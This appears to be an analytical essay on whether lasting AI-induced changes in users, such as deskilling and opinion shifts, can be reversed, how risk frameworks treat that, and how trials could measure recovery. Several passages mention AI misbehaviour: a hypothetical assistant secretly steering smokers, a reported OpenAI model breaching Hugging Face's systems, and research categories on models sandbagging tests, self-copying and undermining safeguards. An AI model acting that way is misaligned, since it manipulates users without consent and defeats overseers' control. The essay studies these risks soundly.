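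Later gladness can be a poor reason even for one's own choices. Pettigrew retells an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, in which a woman can try to become pregnant now or in three months. Because she has a virus, a child she conceives now would very likely get an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she goes ahead, she will love that child, would not exchange it for another, and will be glad she didn't wait, but this does not make it sensible to conceive now.

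Pettigrew finds it inadequate to approve only those changes that people welcome both before and after. One problem is that the earlier self can veto a change the later self would welcome. A teenager who hates reading may refuse every book, yet at thirty be grateful to the teacher who insisted. Another problem is that people cannot always judge a change in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience "transformative" if it is radically new to a person and changes them fundamentally. People cannot know what such an experience will be like until they have had it.

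People may also be content whatever happens. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the standard has no unique answer for transformative choices, because a person might be happy as a parent and equally happy without children. They suggest that other measures of welfare might break the tie, though such different lives may be hard to compare on one scale. For a companion chatbot, a reviewer could use measures that don't depend on whether users have come to love it, such as their sleep, health and finances, or whether anyone would notice if they fell ill.

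Pettigrew's own proposal builds on an earlier account of big decisions that combines the values a person holds at different times instead of relying on those from a single time. That seems fairer than considering only the later self's values, but it becomes risky when a company chooses what the later self will be like. If strong enthusiasm after the change can outweigh mild reluctance before it, a developer can get a more favorable result by making users more enthusiastic.

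Sometimes people can try a change, reverse it, and then judge whether they want it. Pugh describes a patient with Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulation relieved severe movement problems but caused mania, which left the patient unable to make decisions. When doctors switched the stimulator off, the mania ended and the movement problems returned. They then asked the patient, who chose to have it switched back on and live on a psychiatric ward rather than leave it off and live in a nursing home. Because the effect was reversible, the patient could choose with a clear mind after experiencing both conditions.

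Developers could copy this by giving new users a month with an assistant and a month without it, then asking during the break whether they want to continue. But the method is weakest when changes last, which is when reviewers need it most. If a month of use has left someone with a new habit or opinion that persists after the system is switched off, the system has already changed the person answering the question.

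### Asking before the change

The consent view avoids some of these problems. It requires only that people know a lasting change is likely and agree to take the risk, as patients do before an operation with an uncertain outcome. They do not have to predict whether they will like the change.

Critics can object that people change one another all the time without asking. Friends influence each other's taste in music, and Pettigrew cites evidence that emigrants partly adopt the values of their new country. If all such influence needed consent, novelists could not publish without their readers' permission. The best reply is that the consent view applies to changes that someone designs or foresees without telling the person affected. It covers a developer who knows that an app makes people dependent on it and does not tell them, but not a friend who recommends a band.

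This reply works, but it implies that something other than persistence makes the change wrong. Tricking someone into an opinion means deciding for them, which is wrong even if they drop the opinion an hour later. Persistence makes the wrong worse, because the person cannot simply reconsider once they learn the truth. But a reviewer can find the wrong even where the residual effect is zero.

The duration and consent views can disagree even when the change is beneficial. Suppose a general-purpose assistant secretly steers every smoker who uses it away from cigarettes, including those who have said they enjoy smoking and mean to continue. On the duration view, this is an excellent product. On the consent view, the developer has wronged those smokers, even if most of them are grateful later. The developer could instead have offered a program for quitting and let people join it, which would have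 respected all the smokers but helped fewer of them. People who care mainly about health will see that as a serious loss, and knowing how long the change lasts cannot settle their disagreement with people who put autonomy first.

Under the consent view, developers must disclose lasting effects and give users a real chance to refuse. A ban is seldom justified, because it would also take the choice away from people who want the change. A reviewer would ask the developer to tell users which lasting effects it expects, to leave features with strong effects off until users turn them on, and to ask for consent again when it learns more about them. Disclosing the effects only in the terms of service would not be enough. Children need more protection because their values are still forming and they have less experience to judge by, and so do workers whose employer orders them to use a system, because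 they may lose their jobs if they refuse.

Consent also has to come from the people who bear the loss, which can be hard to arrange when doctors lose their skill at detecting disease. A hospital can warn its doctors that detection software may weaken that skill, and the doctors can accept the risk. But a patient whose cancer a doctor misses during an outage three years later has not agreed to it and may never have heard of the software. Because the doctors cannot consent for that patient, the hospital has to make sure that its patients as a whole are better off with the software, counting the cancers that doctors may miss when it is unavailable.

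## What existing risk frameworks say about reversibility

Human rights bodies, the European Union and AI companies all include reversibility in their rules on risk, usually as one factor among several. They differ over what has to be reversible, who judges it, and what follows if it isn't. Most drafters seem to have had a harmful event or decision in mind, such as a cyberattack or a wrongly refused loan. A slow change in the people who use a system fits their definitions less well.

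### Irremediable harm to human rights

The idea of weighing reversibility came into business practice through the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, companies should look for ways their activities harm people's rights and, if they cannot address every harm at once, start with the most severe. The commentary on Principle 14 defines severity by an impact's "scale, scope and irremediable character", meaning how grave it is, how many people it affects, and whether anyone can put it right.

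Principle 24 also gives priority to harms that a delayed response would make irremediable. The loss of the skill that fell below its threshold after nine weeks of AI use is close to being such a harm, because the training needed to restore the skill grew with each week of delay. A company that followed the principle would offer the training at once.

In a 2012 guide to the principles, the UN human rights office defined harm as irremediable to the extent that people cannot be returned to a situation at least equivalent to their earlier one. Compensation counts only to the extent that it helps restore that situation. Any one of the three grounds can make an impact severe, so a company cannot dismiss an irreversible harm just because few people suffer it. Taken literally, though, this rule would make even a trivial harm severe if it was permanent, and Pugh's example of a surgical scar shows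 why that goes too far.

The earlier situation is also the wrong baseline for skills that never form. The trainee lawyer who let AI do the drafting never learned to draft, so by this definition there is nothing to restore.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has adapted the UN's list for AI. Its HUDERIA methodology is a voluntary guide to assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors consider the scale, scope and reversibility of a possible harm, along with its probability. They then plan how to reduce the risks, and they repeat the assessment while the system is in use.

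Because HUDERIA covers democracy as well as individual rights, assessors could include a lasting shift in many voters' opinions even if no single voter had a complaint. Rating reversibility separately also helps them distinguish a tool that makes one user in a hundred permanently lose a skill from one that makes every user lose the same skill for a week. But assessors who have already allowed for duration when rating scale should not count it again under reversibility.

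### Article 7 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places most of its obligations on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Others serve uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Under Article 7, the European Commission can add a use to Annex III if it belongs to an area already listed there and poses at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the existing entries. To judge the risk, the Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how intense the harm could be, whether people can opt out, and how much good the system does.

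Under point (i), the Commission considers how far "the outcome produced involving an AI system is easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical solutions available. The word "outcome" best fits a decision, such as an AI system wrongly rejecting a student's university application, which staff can reverse by admitting the student. It could also cover a lost skill, such as a doctor's ability to spot tumors, which fixing the software would not restore. But the mention of technical solutions suggests that the drafters were thinking of outputs and records.

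Point (i) ends with an exception for outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights, which never count as easily reversible. Since the Commission can list a use only if it poses a risk of such harm, the exception applies to every serious candidate. It is useful because it stops providers from arguing that a harm is easily reversible because an injured patient will recover or a rejected applicant can appeal. But it also means that point (i) hardly helps the Commission distinguish a harm that lasts a week from one that lasts a lifetime. The Commission could still consider that difference under point (f), which covers the extent of the harm.

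Under Article 7, a lost skill matters only if it leads to harm to health, safety or rights. If an app leaves drivers unable to read a map but causes no such harm, the Commission has no ground for listing it as high-risk, even if the loss is permanent.

The Commission judges types of use under Article 7, so a hospital deciding whether to buy a particular product does not apply that article. Once a use is on the list, providers have to manage its risks, design for human oversight, and monitor the system after release. Adding a use takes time because the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object and can extend this period by another three.

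The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, also delayed the obligations. It moved the starting date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 7 is in the same part of the Act and follows the same dates. The European Union said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

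Systems already on the market when the obligations start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. By then, people may have used some of these systems for years. Opower customers' energy savings faded much more slowly after two years of letters than after the first few letters, so the effects of AI systems may be harder to reverse if regulation starts late.

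### The EU code for general-purpose AI

Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models can voluntarily sign an EU code of practice as a way of complying with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code covers systemic risks, meaning risks that come from the most advanced models and can spread widely through the EU. Appendix 1.2.2 defines a risk as difficult or impossible to reverse if it causes permanent changes or "creates persistent changes that require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate".

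This wording is not limited to decisions or records, so it can include changes in people. It covers the effort and resources that recovery requires, and "time" also brings in effects that fade on their own but very slowly. "Extraordinary" is hard to interpret because the appendix doesn't specify whether it applies to each person or to everyone together. Suppose 100,000 doctors each need a two-day refresher course. That is a minor inconvenience for each doctor, but it adds up to 200,000 working days, or about 900 years of one doctor's working time.

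The code lists irreversibility as one of six "contributing" characteristics of systemic risk, alongside others such as how quickly the harm can occur and whether it can set off further risks. It separately lists three essential characteristics: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and this impact can spread at scale. On the natural reading, a risk must have all three essential characteristics to be systemic, even if it is permanent, but it does not have to be hard to reverse.

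Widespread deskilling might not qualify because it may not be specific to high-impact capabilities. Students can hand their homework to a small, cheap model, so deskilling does not require the most advanced one. But a stronger model can take over work that older models could not do, such as a difficult diagnosis, and people then lose practice at that work too. A provider could reasonably reach either conclusion.

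The provider makes this judgment itself, at least before it puts a model on the market, and updates it as circumstances change. Signatories must always assess four risks, whatever their characteristics: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For any other risk, irreversibility is a reason to add it to the provider's list. The provider then estimates the harm's probability and severity and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. Irreversibility can raise the severity estimate but has no separate role at that stage.

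Withdrawing a model also ends the duty to monitor it. The code defines post-market monitoring as lasting until the provider retires the model from the market, but users only begin to recover once they stop using it. Unless a provider withdraws the model from some users earlier, it can fulfill this duty without learning whether users recover. The European Commission lists support for scientific studies of a model's effects as one monitoring method, so a provider could fund a follow-up study, but the definition doesn't require the study to continue after the model is retired.

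### OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" risks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding which dangers to test for, has three "tracked categories" of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI based these five criteria partly on a framework by Meta. The last criterion means that the severe harm is either felt immediately or inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it.

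Because of the word "or", the criterion tests reversibility only for slow harms. A sudden harm qualifies even if people could repair it. The criterion excludes only slow harm that people could repair, presumably because they would have time to notice it and respond. This reasoning is weak for skills. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people's output can look good while their own ability decays, so people may not notice the loss until it is large.

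Gradual deskilling would have to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria. It most easily meets the first, which requires a causal pathway to severe harm. Doctors who rely on an AI system could lose the skill to work without it and then miss cancers when it fails. The evidence that this happens is mixed, but the criterion requires only a plausible pathway.

Measurability is a greater obstacle because OpenAI requires capability evaluations that closely track the potential for harm, and deskilling also depends on how people use the model. The two tutors in the Turkish mathematics experiment used the same model, but only the unrestricted one did clear damage. A test of the model's mathematical ability would have given the same result for both. To measure deskilling, OpenAI would have to test people over months instead.

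OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Deskilling could reach this level if it lasted. Suppose ten million workers each lose skills worth $2,000 a year. The damage is $20 billion if they recover after one year, which is below the threshold, but $200 billion if the loss lasts ten years. Whether a harm is severe enough to track can therefore depend on how long it lasts.

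A risk is "net new" if it could not occur in the same form, including at the same scale or cost, with 2021 tools and without frontier AI. The risk from the software in the Polish colonoscopy study is not net new, because the centers introduced that software in 2021. A loss of diagnostic skill across all of medicine might be net new, because no tool available in 2021 could have taken over so much of a doctor's thinking.

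The last criterion requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. Deskilling is not instantaneous, so it would have to be irremediable, but a refresher course is usually feasible. Strict hysteresis does not qualify either, because by definition some intervention can reverse it. Only permanent change would qualify, for example if the last people able to teach a skill had retired. Ordinary deskilling therefore fails this criterion, and probably the measurability criterion too.

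OpenAI also keeps a list of "research categories" for capabilities that do not meet all five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Deskilling might fit better there, though none of the five entries in the 2025 version concerns users' abilities. The entries cover models that act on their own for long periods, underperform in tests on purpose, copy themselves, undermine safeguards, or help with nuclear and radiological threats.

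At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in a tracked category needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. These rules have affected OpenAI's training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported signs that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another OpenAI model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

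OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates to 2023. The changes OpenAI described concern monitoring, alignment and security, not lasting effects on users. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) still assesses the same three tracked categories.

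### Monitoring for manipulation after release

The first version of the Preparedness Framework also tracked persuasion. Its Critical threshold was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025, promising in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. It said persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The blogger agrees that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but thinks this does not excuse OpenAI from tracking it. A gradual shift in opinion is neither instantaneous nor clearly irremediable, so the fifth criterion alone might exclude it.

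OpenAI returned to manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a document for regulators published on May 28. It explains how the company's practices meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU code, while the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of OpenAI's approach. The new framework covers the four risks that the code requires, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm before release for the other three risks, but considers monitoring after release the better method for manipulation in many cases.

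OpenAI gives the example of an influence operation, in which someone uses a model to sway public opinion. Testing the model alone cannot show who will run such a campaign or how many people it will reach, but monitoring may reveal many accounts sending the same message. OpenAI also calls its approach exploratory because the field is new.

Monitoring can stop a campaign, but it does not undo the campaign's effect on people it has already persuaded. Suppose a chatbot campaign moves voters by 10 points on some issue, and OpenAI shuts it down three weeks before an election. If the effect halves every three weeks, as GPT-4o's effect on policy opinions may have done, voters who talked to the chatbot on its last day are still 5 points from their old view when they vote. The shift may fade entirely by the following summer, but the election result stands. Fast detection reduces the number of people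 the campaign reaches. To undo the effect on those it did reach, OpenAI would have to contact them, and a correction works best if it comes soon.

Tests before release are also more practical than this preference suggests. A developer could repeat Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy beliefs with a new model and contact the participants again a month later. The EU code calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, based at least on model capabilities, for each of the four required risks. OpenAI has defined such tiers for three of them, but not yet for manipulation.

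In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a capability with its own critical level. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. This makes manipulation one of the capabilities to test for, but the level is defined by the size of the change and the amount of harm, not by how long the change lasts.

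Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has concentrated on catastrophes. The original 2023 version defined these as devastation that an AI model causes directly, and its examples, which resemble OpenAI's, were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An error that a doctor makes after years of relying on AI would hardly count as directly caused by the model.

### A diagnostic assistant under each framework

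The table compares the six texts that bear most closely on reversibility.

| Text | What has to be reversible | Who judges | When | What follows if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | Harm to people's rights | The company | Before and during an activity | The company gives the harm priority |
| HUDERIA | Harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Whoever assesses the system | Throughout the system's life | The risk weighs more in the plan to reduce harm |
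| EU AI Act, Article 7 | The "outcome" involving an AI system | The European Commission | When it revises the list of high-risk uses | A reason to list the use |
| EU code of practice (European Commission) | Changes that follow once a risk occurs | The model's provider | Before release, with later updates | A reason to treat the risk as systemic |
| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | Severe harm, unless it is immediate | OpenAI | When it reviews its categories | The risk can be tracked if it meets four other criteria |
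| Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI) | Not part of its definition of systemic risk | OpenAI | Before and after release | No separate consequence |

Suppose a company sells hospitals a diagnostic assistant built on an OpenAI model. Radiologists find 88 percent of cancers with it. After two years of use, they find 72 percent without it, while radiologists who never had the assistant find 80 percent. The residual effect is −8 points, and six months of supervised practice would close the gap.

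Under the UN principles, whether the harm is remediable depends on whose harm the company considers. The radiologists can regain their skills, but a patient whose cancer they miss during an outage may die. The right to health belongs to the patient, so the company and its hospitals should treat the risk as severe and act before outages occur, for example by scheduling regular practice without the assistant. A HUDERIA assessment would reach a similar result, but it would also include the probability of an outage. An assessor who rated only the doctors' loss of skill would call the harm reversible and overlook the main concern, which is harm to patients.

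The Commission would probably not need Article 7 for this assistant. It is most likely a medical device that requires outside approval, which makes it high-risk without an entry in Annex III. The Act's requirements for such high-risk systems start to apply on August 2, 2028. If the company sells the assistant before then and never changes its design significantly, many private hospitals could keep using it without those requirements ever applying. Where they do apply, the assistant's design must help doctors stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. That may reduce errors while the assistant is running, but it does not guarantee that doctors keep the skill to work without it. The European Union also requires hospitals to support their staff's AI literacy, but understanding an AI system is a different skill from reading a scan without one.

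The EU code binds OpenAI as the model's provider, if it has signed, but not the company that built the assistant. Deskilling is not among the four required risks, so OpenAI would have to decide whether deskilling is a systemic risk. Six months of practice for every radiologist in Europe might well count as "extraordinary effort", but OpenAI could answer that weaker models cause the same loss of skill. If OpenAI did classify deskilling as systemic, it would have to set an acceptable limit and act when the model exceeded that limit.

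The Preparedness Framework would not cover doctors' loss of skill, because supervised practice is a feasible remedy and tests of the model would not measure the loss.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". Two years of fading skill would not count as a single incident, but an outage could. Suppose the assistant goes down for a day on which hospitals examine a million scans, 5,000 of them with cancer. Radiologists who had used it would miss 400 more cancers than colleagues who had never used it. If one in five of those patients died as a result, the outage would have caused 80 deaths. The deaths would be spread over several years, however, and OpenAI would have to trace them to that day. Even then, the case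 would fit none of the framework's four categories, because nobody had attacked anything, built a weapon, manipulated the public or lost control of the model.

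## How reversibility could be measured and used in a decision

The eight-point gap between the two groups of radiologists was an assumption. For a real product, someone would have to measure the gap, track it until it closes or stops shrinking, and decide what the result means for the release. Drug researchers have long studied what happens when a treatment stops, and reviewers of AI systems can borrow their methods.

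### What drug researchers do when a treatment stops

In a crossover trial, each patient gets two treatments, one after the other, in random order. Because patients serve as their own comparison, such a trial can be as precise as one with separate groups while using half as many people or fewer, as *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains. But the first treatment may still have an effect when the second begins, which researchers call carryover. They usually address it with a washout period, in which patients take nothing until the first treatment wears off. For a drug, researchers can set the length of this period by how fast the body clears it, according to *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*.

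Nobody knows how long a habit or a loss of skill takes to reverse. Trials of exercise, brain stimulation and other non-drug treatments have the same problem. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease* covers 18 such trials. Nine had no washout period, and the other nine had one with no stated reason for its length.

Carryover can make a harmful AI tool look better than it is. In a crossover trial with two-year periods, the radiologists who started without the assistant would go from finding 80 percent of cancers to 88 percent when they got it, a gain of 8 points. Those who started with it would fall from 88 to 72 percent when they lost it, a drop of 16 points. Averaging the two differences would give a benefit of 12 points, when the true benefit is 8. A washout period would not correct this if the radiologists did not regain their lost skill. It would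 be better to add a group that works without the assistant in both periods, and to treat the carryover as a result in its own right.

In a randomized withdrawal trial, all patients first take the drug, and researchers then randomly assign them to continue it or switch to a placebo. The FDA, the American drug regulator, considers this useful for showing that a drug still works after long use, because patients spend only a short time on the placebo. The FDA cites a trial of sodium oxybate, a drug for cataplexy (sudden attacks of muscle weakness), in 55 people who had taken it for 7 to 44 months. Over two weeks, the median number of attacks rose by 21 among those who switched to the placebo and did not change among those who stayed on the drug.

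A company could do the same by switching an assistant off for a random half of its staff. Like a deactivation experiment, this compares current users with former users, so it cannot measure the residual effect. It can also make a useless tool look valuable, because workers might do no better with an assistant than they did before they had it, but do worse once they lose it. The FDA warns of this problem with drugs. Patients may have become so used to a drug that it no longer helps them, and still get worse when they stop. The FDA therefore suggests reducing the dose slowly, which for an assistant could mean removing it for one more day a week at each step. It also notes that people who could not tolerate the drug have usually dropped out before such a trial begins, just as people who disliked an assistant will have stopped using it.

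When doctors suspect that a drug is causing a symptom, they can stop the drug to see whether the symptom goes away, then restart it to see whether the symptom returns. The FDA describes a study of 84 older patients who had coughed while taking a common type of blood pressure drug. The researchers gave them lisinopril, a drug of that type, to confirm that it made them cough, then stopped it for four weeks until the cough disappeared. They then randomly assigned the patients to lisinopril or one of two other drugs. On lisinopril, 97 percent coughed again, compared with 18 and 21 percent on the others.

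Someone who has slept badly since installing a companion app could try two weeks without it and two weeks with it. This test works for effects that fade quickly. If the app has a lasting effect, stopping changes nothing, and the user may wrongly conclude that the app was not the cause. A reviewer therefore cannot use it to rule out lasting harm. Restarting the app would also be wrong if the suspected effect were dangerous, such as suicidal thoughts.

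Recovery groups in animal toxicology come closest to a direct test of reversibility. Researchers give animals a drug for some weeks, then examine the organs of most of them and keep the rest alive without the drug to see whether any damage heals. *CRB-701* reports a 29-day study of a cancer drug in which each dose group had 20 rats, plus 10 more for a four-week recovery period. A 91-day study in *Signaling-specific inhibition of the CB1 receptor for cannabis use disorder* added recovery animals only at the highest dose and in the control group, and also checked for delayed effects. Such recovery periods are common, and *How important are concurrent vehicle control groups* reports them in 17 of 20 long monkey studies at one German laboratory.

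An AI developer could copy this by continuing to test some participants for months after a pilot ends, alongside people who never had the tool. The extra testing costs little compared with the pilot, since the developer has already recruited the people and designed the tests.

### A trial with four arms

A fuller trial can combine these methods. Suppose a tax helpline is considering an assistant that finds answers for call handlers during calls. For one year, randomly chosen handlers use it while others do the same work without it. Researchers then randomly assign the users to three groups. One keeps the assistant, one loses it, and one loses it and takes a 12-hour refresher course within the next month. Everyone answers 100 questions without the assistant one day, one month and six months after the withdrawal.

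| Arm | One day | One month | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exposed | 60 | 61 | 64 |
| Continued use | 52 | 52 | 53 |
| Use, then withdrawal | 52 | 55 | 59 |
| Use, then withdrawal with retraining | 52 | 60 | 64 |

Subtracting the first row from the third gives residual effects of −8, −6 and −5 points. The gap narrowed by only 3 points in six months because the never-exposed handlers improved by 4 points while the former users improved by 7. Without that comparison, the former users would seem to have recovered almost completely. Most experiments so far, including those of Liu and colleagues, measured only the equivalent of the first column.

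If the residual effect shrinks by the same proportion each month, two tests taken *t* months apart give its half-life:

half-life = t · ln 2 / ln(D(0) / D(t))

The first two tests give a half-life of 2.4 months. Researchers who stopped testing after a month would have predicted a gap of only 1.4 points at six months, but the gap at the last test is 5 points. The first and last tests together give a half-life of almost nine months. Part of the loss seems to fade quickly and the rest slowly or not at all. Another test after a year would help show whether the remaining gap is still closing.

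In the retraining arm, 12 hours of training closed the gap, so recovery takes at most 12 hours of training per handler. Researchers could find out whether a shorter course would be enough by randomly varying its length. They might also give the course to some handlers who were never exposed. If those handlers gained just as much, the course would have compensated for the loss without undoing it.

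In the arm with continued use, the gap grows from 8 to 11 points, so handlers who lost the assistant six months later would start further behind.

The result also depends on what the never-exposed people do in the meantime. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, which sets out a similar trial for fact-checking, gives a hypothetical example. People who practiced with AI and people who practiced without it both later get 70 percent of new claims right on their own, while people who did something unrelated get 60 percent. The AI users have lost nothing compared with those who practiced without AI, and gained 10 points compared with those who did something unrelated. For the helpline, the right comparison is handlers who do the same job without the assistant, because that is what the users would otherwise have been doing.

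Because tests can also teach people something, the fact-checking protocol uses new claims each time and lets researchers randomly assign some participants to skip an earlier test. At the helpline, some handlers in each arm could take only the last test, which would show whether the earlier tests had sped up recovery.

Feelings and beliefs are harder to test than tax rules. *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* points out that people may adopt an AI system's description of them, so their later agreement with it is not independent evidence that it is accurate. A user whose chatbot has suggested for months that they are anxious may well tick "anxious" on a questionnaire. Researchers could ask a clinician who has not seen the chatbot's judgment to assess the user, or they could record behavior, such as how often the user meets friends.

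### How many people the trial needs

The number of people per arm depends mainly on the smallest effect that researchers want to detect. If δ is that effect in standard deviations, the usual formula is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 15.7 / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 390 people per arm. Halving δ to 0.1 quadruples *n* to about 1,570. If 20 percent drop out, researchers have to recruit about 1,960 per arm, or 7,850 for all four.

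If the helpline's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, 390 handlers per arm are enough to detect the 5-point gap at six months but not to measure the half-life. Each gap would be uncertain by about 3.5 points either way, so the first two tests would be compatible with both a half-life of one month and no fading at all.

Testing handlers before the trial makes the estimates more precise. If these scores have a correlation of 0.7 with later scores, adjusting for them roughly halves the number of people needed. Researchers may have to assign whole offices because handlers in the same office share tips, but this increases the number needed. With 20 handlers per office who resemble each other slightly (a correlation of 0.05), 390 per arm becomes about 765. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* asks researchers to state whether they measured the same people in each period.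 This matters for reversibility because an office that hires new handlers can return to its old average even if nobody has recovered.

The lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that people have recovered. The Norwegian colonoscopy study found no significant drop, but its data were also consistent with a large one. To show recovery, researchers have to decide in advance which gap is too small to matter, then check that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies within that margin. If the margin is 0.2 standard deviations and the true gap is zero, a study needs about 430 people per arm to have an 80 percent chance of showing recovery.

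### New models, few non-users and rival products

The helpline trial takes 18 months, while developers may release new models every few weeks. By the time the results are in, the assistant that the handlers used may no longer exist.

People who have never used AI are also becoming harder to find, which Zhao and colleagues give as a reason for studying people who stop using AI instead of people who start. Researchers can still find people who have not used a particular new feature, but most of them will have used other AI tools, so a trial of the feature measures only what it adds. Researchers can also compare tasks instead of people, as Rismanchian and colleagues did with math problems that students could or could not easily paste into a chatbot. This method requires two kinds of task that would have changed in the same way without AI.

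People who lose access to one assistant can switch to another. For their two-week break, Zhao and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that blocked 36 AI service addresses. The extension could also detect ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but the researchers relied on participants to report any use of other assistants on their phones. Of those who completed the final survey, 81 percent had kept to the break.

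Secret AI use distorts the results differently in each arm. Former users who switch to a rival AI get less practice, so their skill recovers more slowly than it would without AI. If never-exposed people start using AI, the measured skill gap between the arms shrinks. For example, if a fifth of them do and lose as much skill as the users, a true gap of 0.2 standard deviations appears as 0.16, and detecting it takes about 610 people per arm instead of 390.

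For some decisions, the reviewer wants to know what happens when competing AI products remain available, as they usually would after a real withdrawal. Researchers could block all AI for half of the former users and only the withdrawn product for the rest.

Dropouts can bias the comparison if more people leave one group than another. In Zhao's trial, 26 percent of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group. The two-week group could earn $80 for staying off AI, while the one-day group could earn about $6. Paying everyone the same for each test would reduce this problem.

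### When less evidence is enough

A trial of this size makes sense only for some systems, just as only some drugs need a recovery study in animals. Under FDA's *M3(R2) Nonclinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials* (2013), a drug generally needs one if experts cannot predict whether the damage will heal, and the damage is either severe at realistic doses or detectable in people only at an advanced stage. It does not need one if doctors can notice the damage early, or if related drugs have a similar effect that has proved manageable. *Fostering Animal Welfare and Advancing 3Rs Principles* describes an advisory group that stopped including recovery animals by default and has experts assess reversibility on paper first.

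By the same reasoning, an assistant that suggests recipes needs no trial, but a diagnostic assistant may need one, because its users' loss of skill could harm patients and would go unnoticed while the assistant worked.

The FDA generally accepts a trend toward recovery instead of proof of full recovery, as long as there is a scientific reason to expect the trend to continue. Relying on a trend is riskier for AI because there is less science to support such a prediction. At the helpline, the gap shrank from 8 to 6 points in a month and then almost stopped closing.

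Evidence from one AI system can sometimes apply to another, as the FDA allows for related drugs. The way the systems help people probably matters most, as with the two tutors in the Turkish mathematics experiment. A reviewer should therefore group products by the kind of help they give and how much of the task they take over, rather than by model name. A trial of a few weeks could then check whether people who use the new version do about as well unaided as people who use the old one.

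Recovery after short use is a poor guide to recovery after long use. The FDA generally accepts a short recovery study if the damage does not get worse with longer dosing. But longer use of AI may well make its effects more durable, as longer exposure did with Opower's letters.

Developers can also build a trial into the release. Many already release features in stages, so they can randomly choose a group to receive the feature last. If a developer with a million users holds the feature back from 1 percent of them for a year, 10,000 people remain unexposed while the other 99 percent get it on time. Even if only a fifth of the unexposed group agrees to take a test, that is 2,000 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. At the end of the year, the developer can switch the feature off for another random group, who become the former users in the comparison.

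But the developer has to be able to contact people after they lose the feature. In *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, Skumanich and Kim (2026) propose monitoring released systems through overall patterns of use, without identifying or tracking individuals. This protects privacy but prevents the developer from following former users. Like any limited release, holdouts also fail to detect collective traps.

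For a hospital or helpline that cannot run a trial, the cheapest option is to hold regular sessions without the assistant, like those proposed after the Polish study. An afternoon a month gives the staff some practice and the manager a series of unaided scores. Without a comparison group that has never used the assistant, the manager cannot tell whether a decline comes from the assistant or from harder questions. The scores also do not show how people would recover after the assistant was withdrawn. They can still give an early warning, which is often enough when skills decline slowly and a refresher course is available.

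### Simulating changes before release

Developers might also predict lasting changes before anyone uses a system. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to do this for recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that people see. They train a model on records of what earlier users saw and chose, so that it learns how people's preferences change. To test a new recommender, they have it offer items to simulated users and use the model to predict each user's choice and new preferences, repeating this many times.

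The researchers then compare the predicted preferences with ones they consider safe. One option is users' initial preferences, and another is the preferences they would develop if they saw random items. Users shown random items are the simulation's closest equivalent of a never-exposed group.

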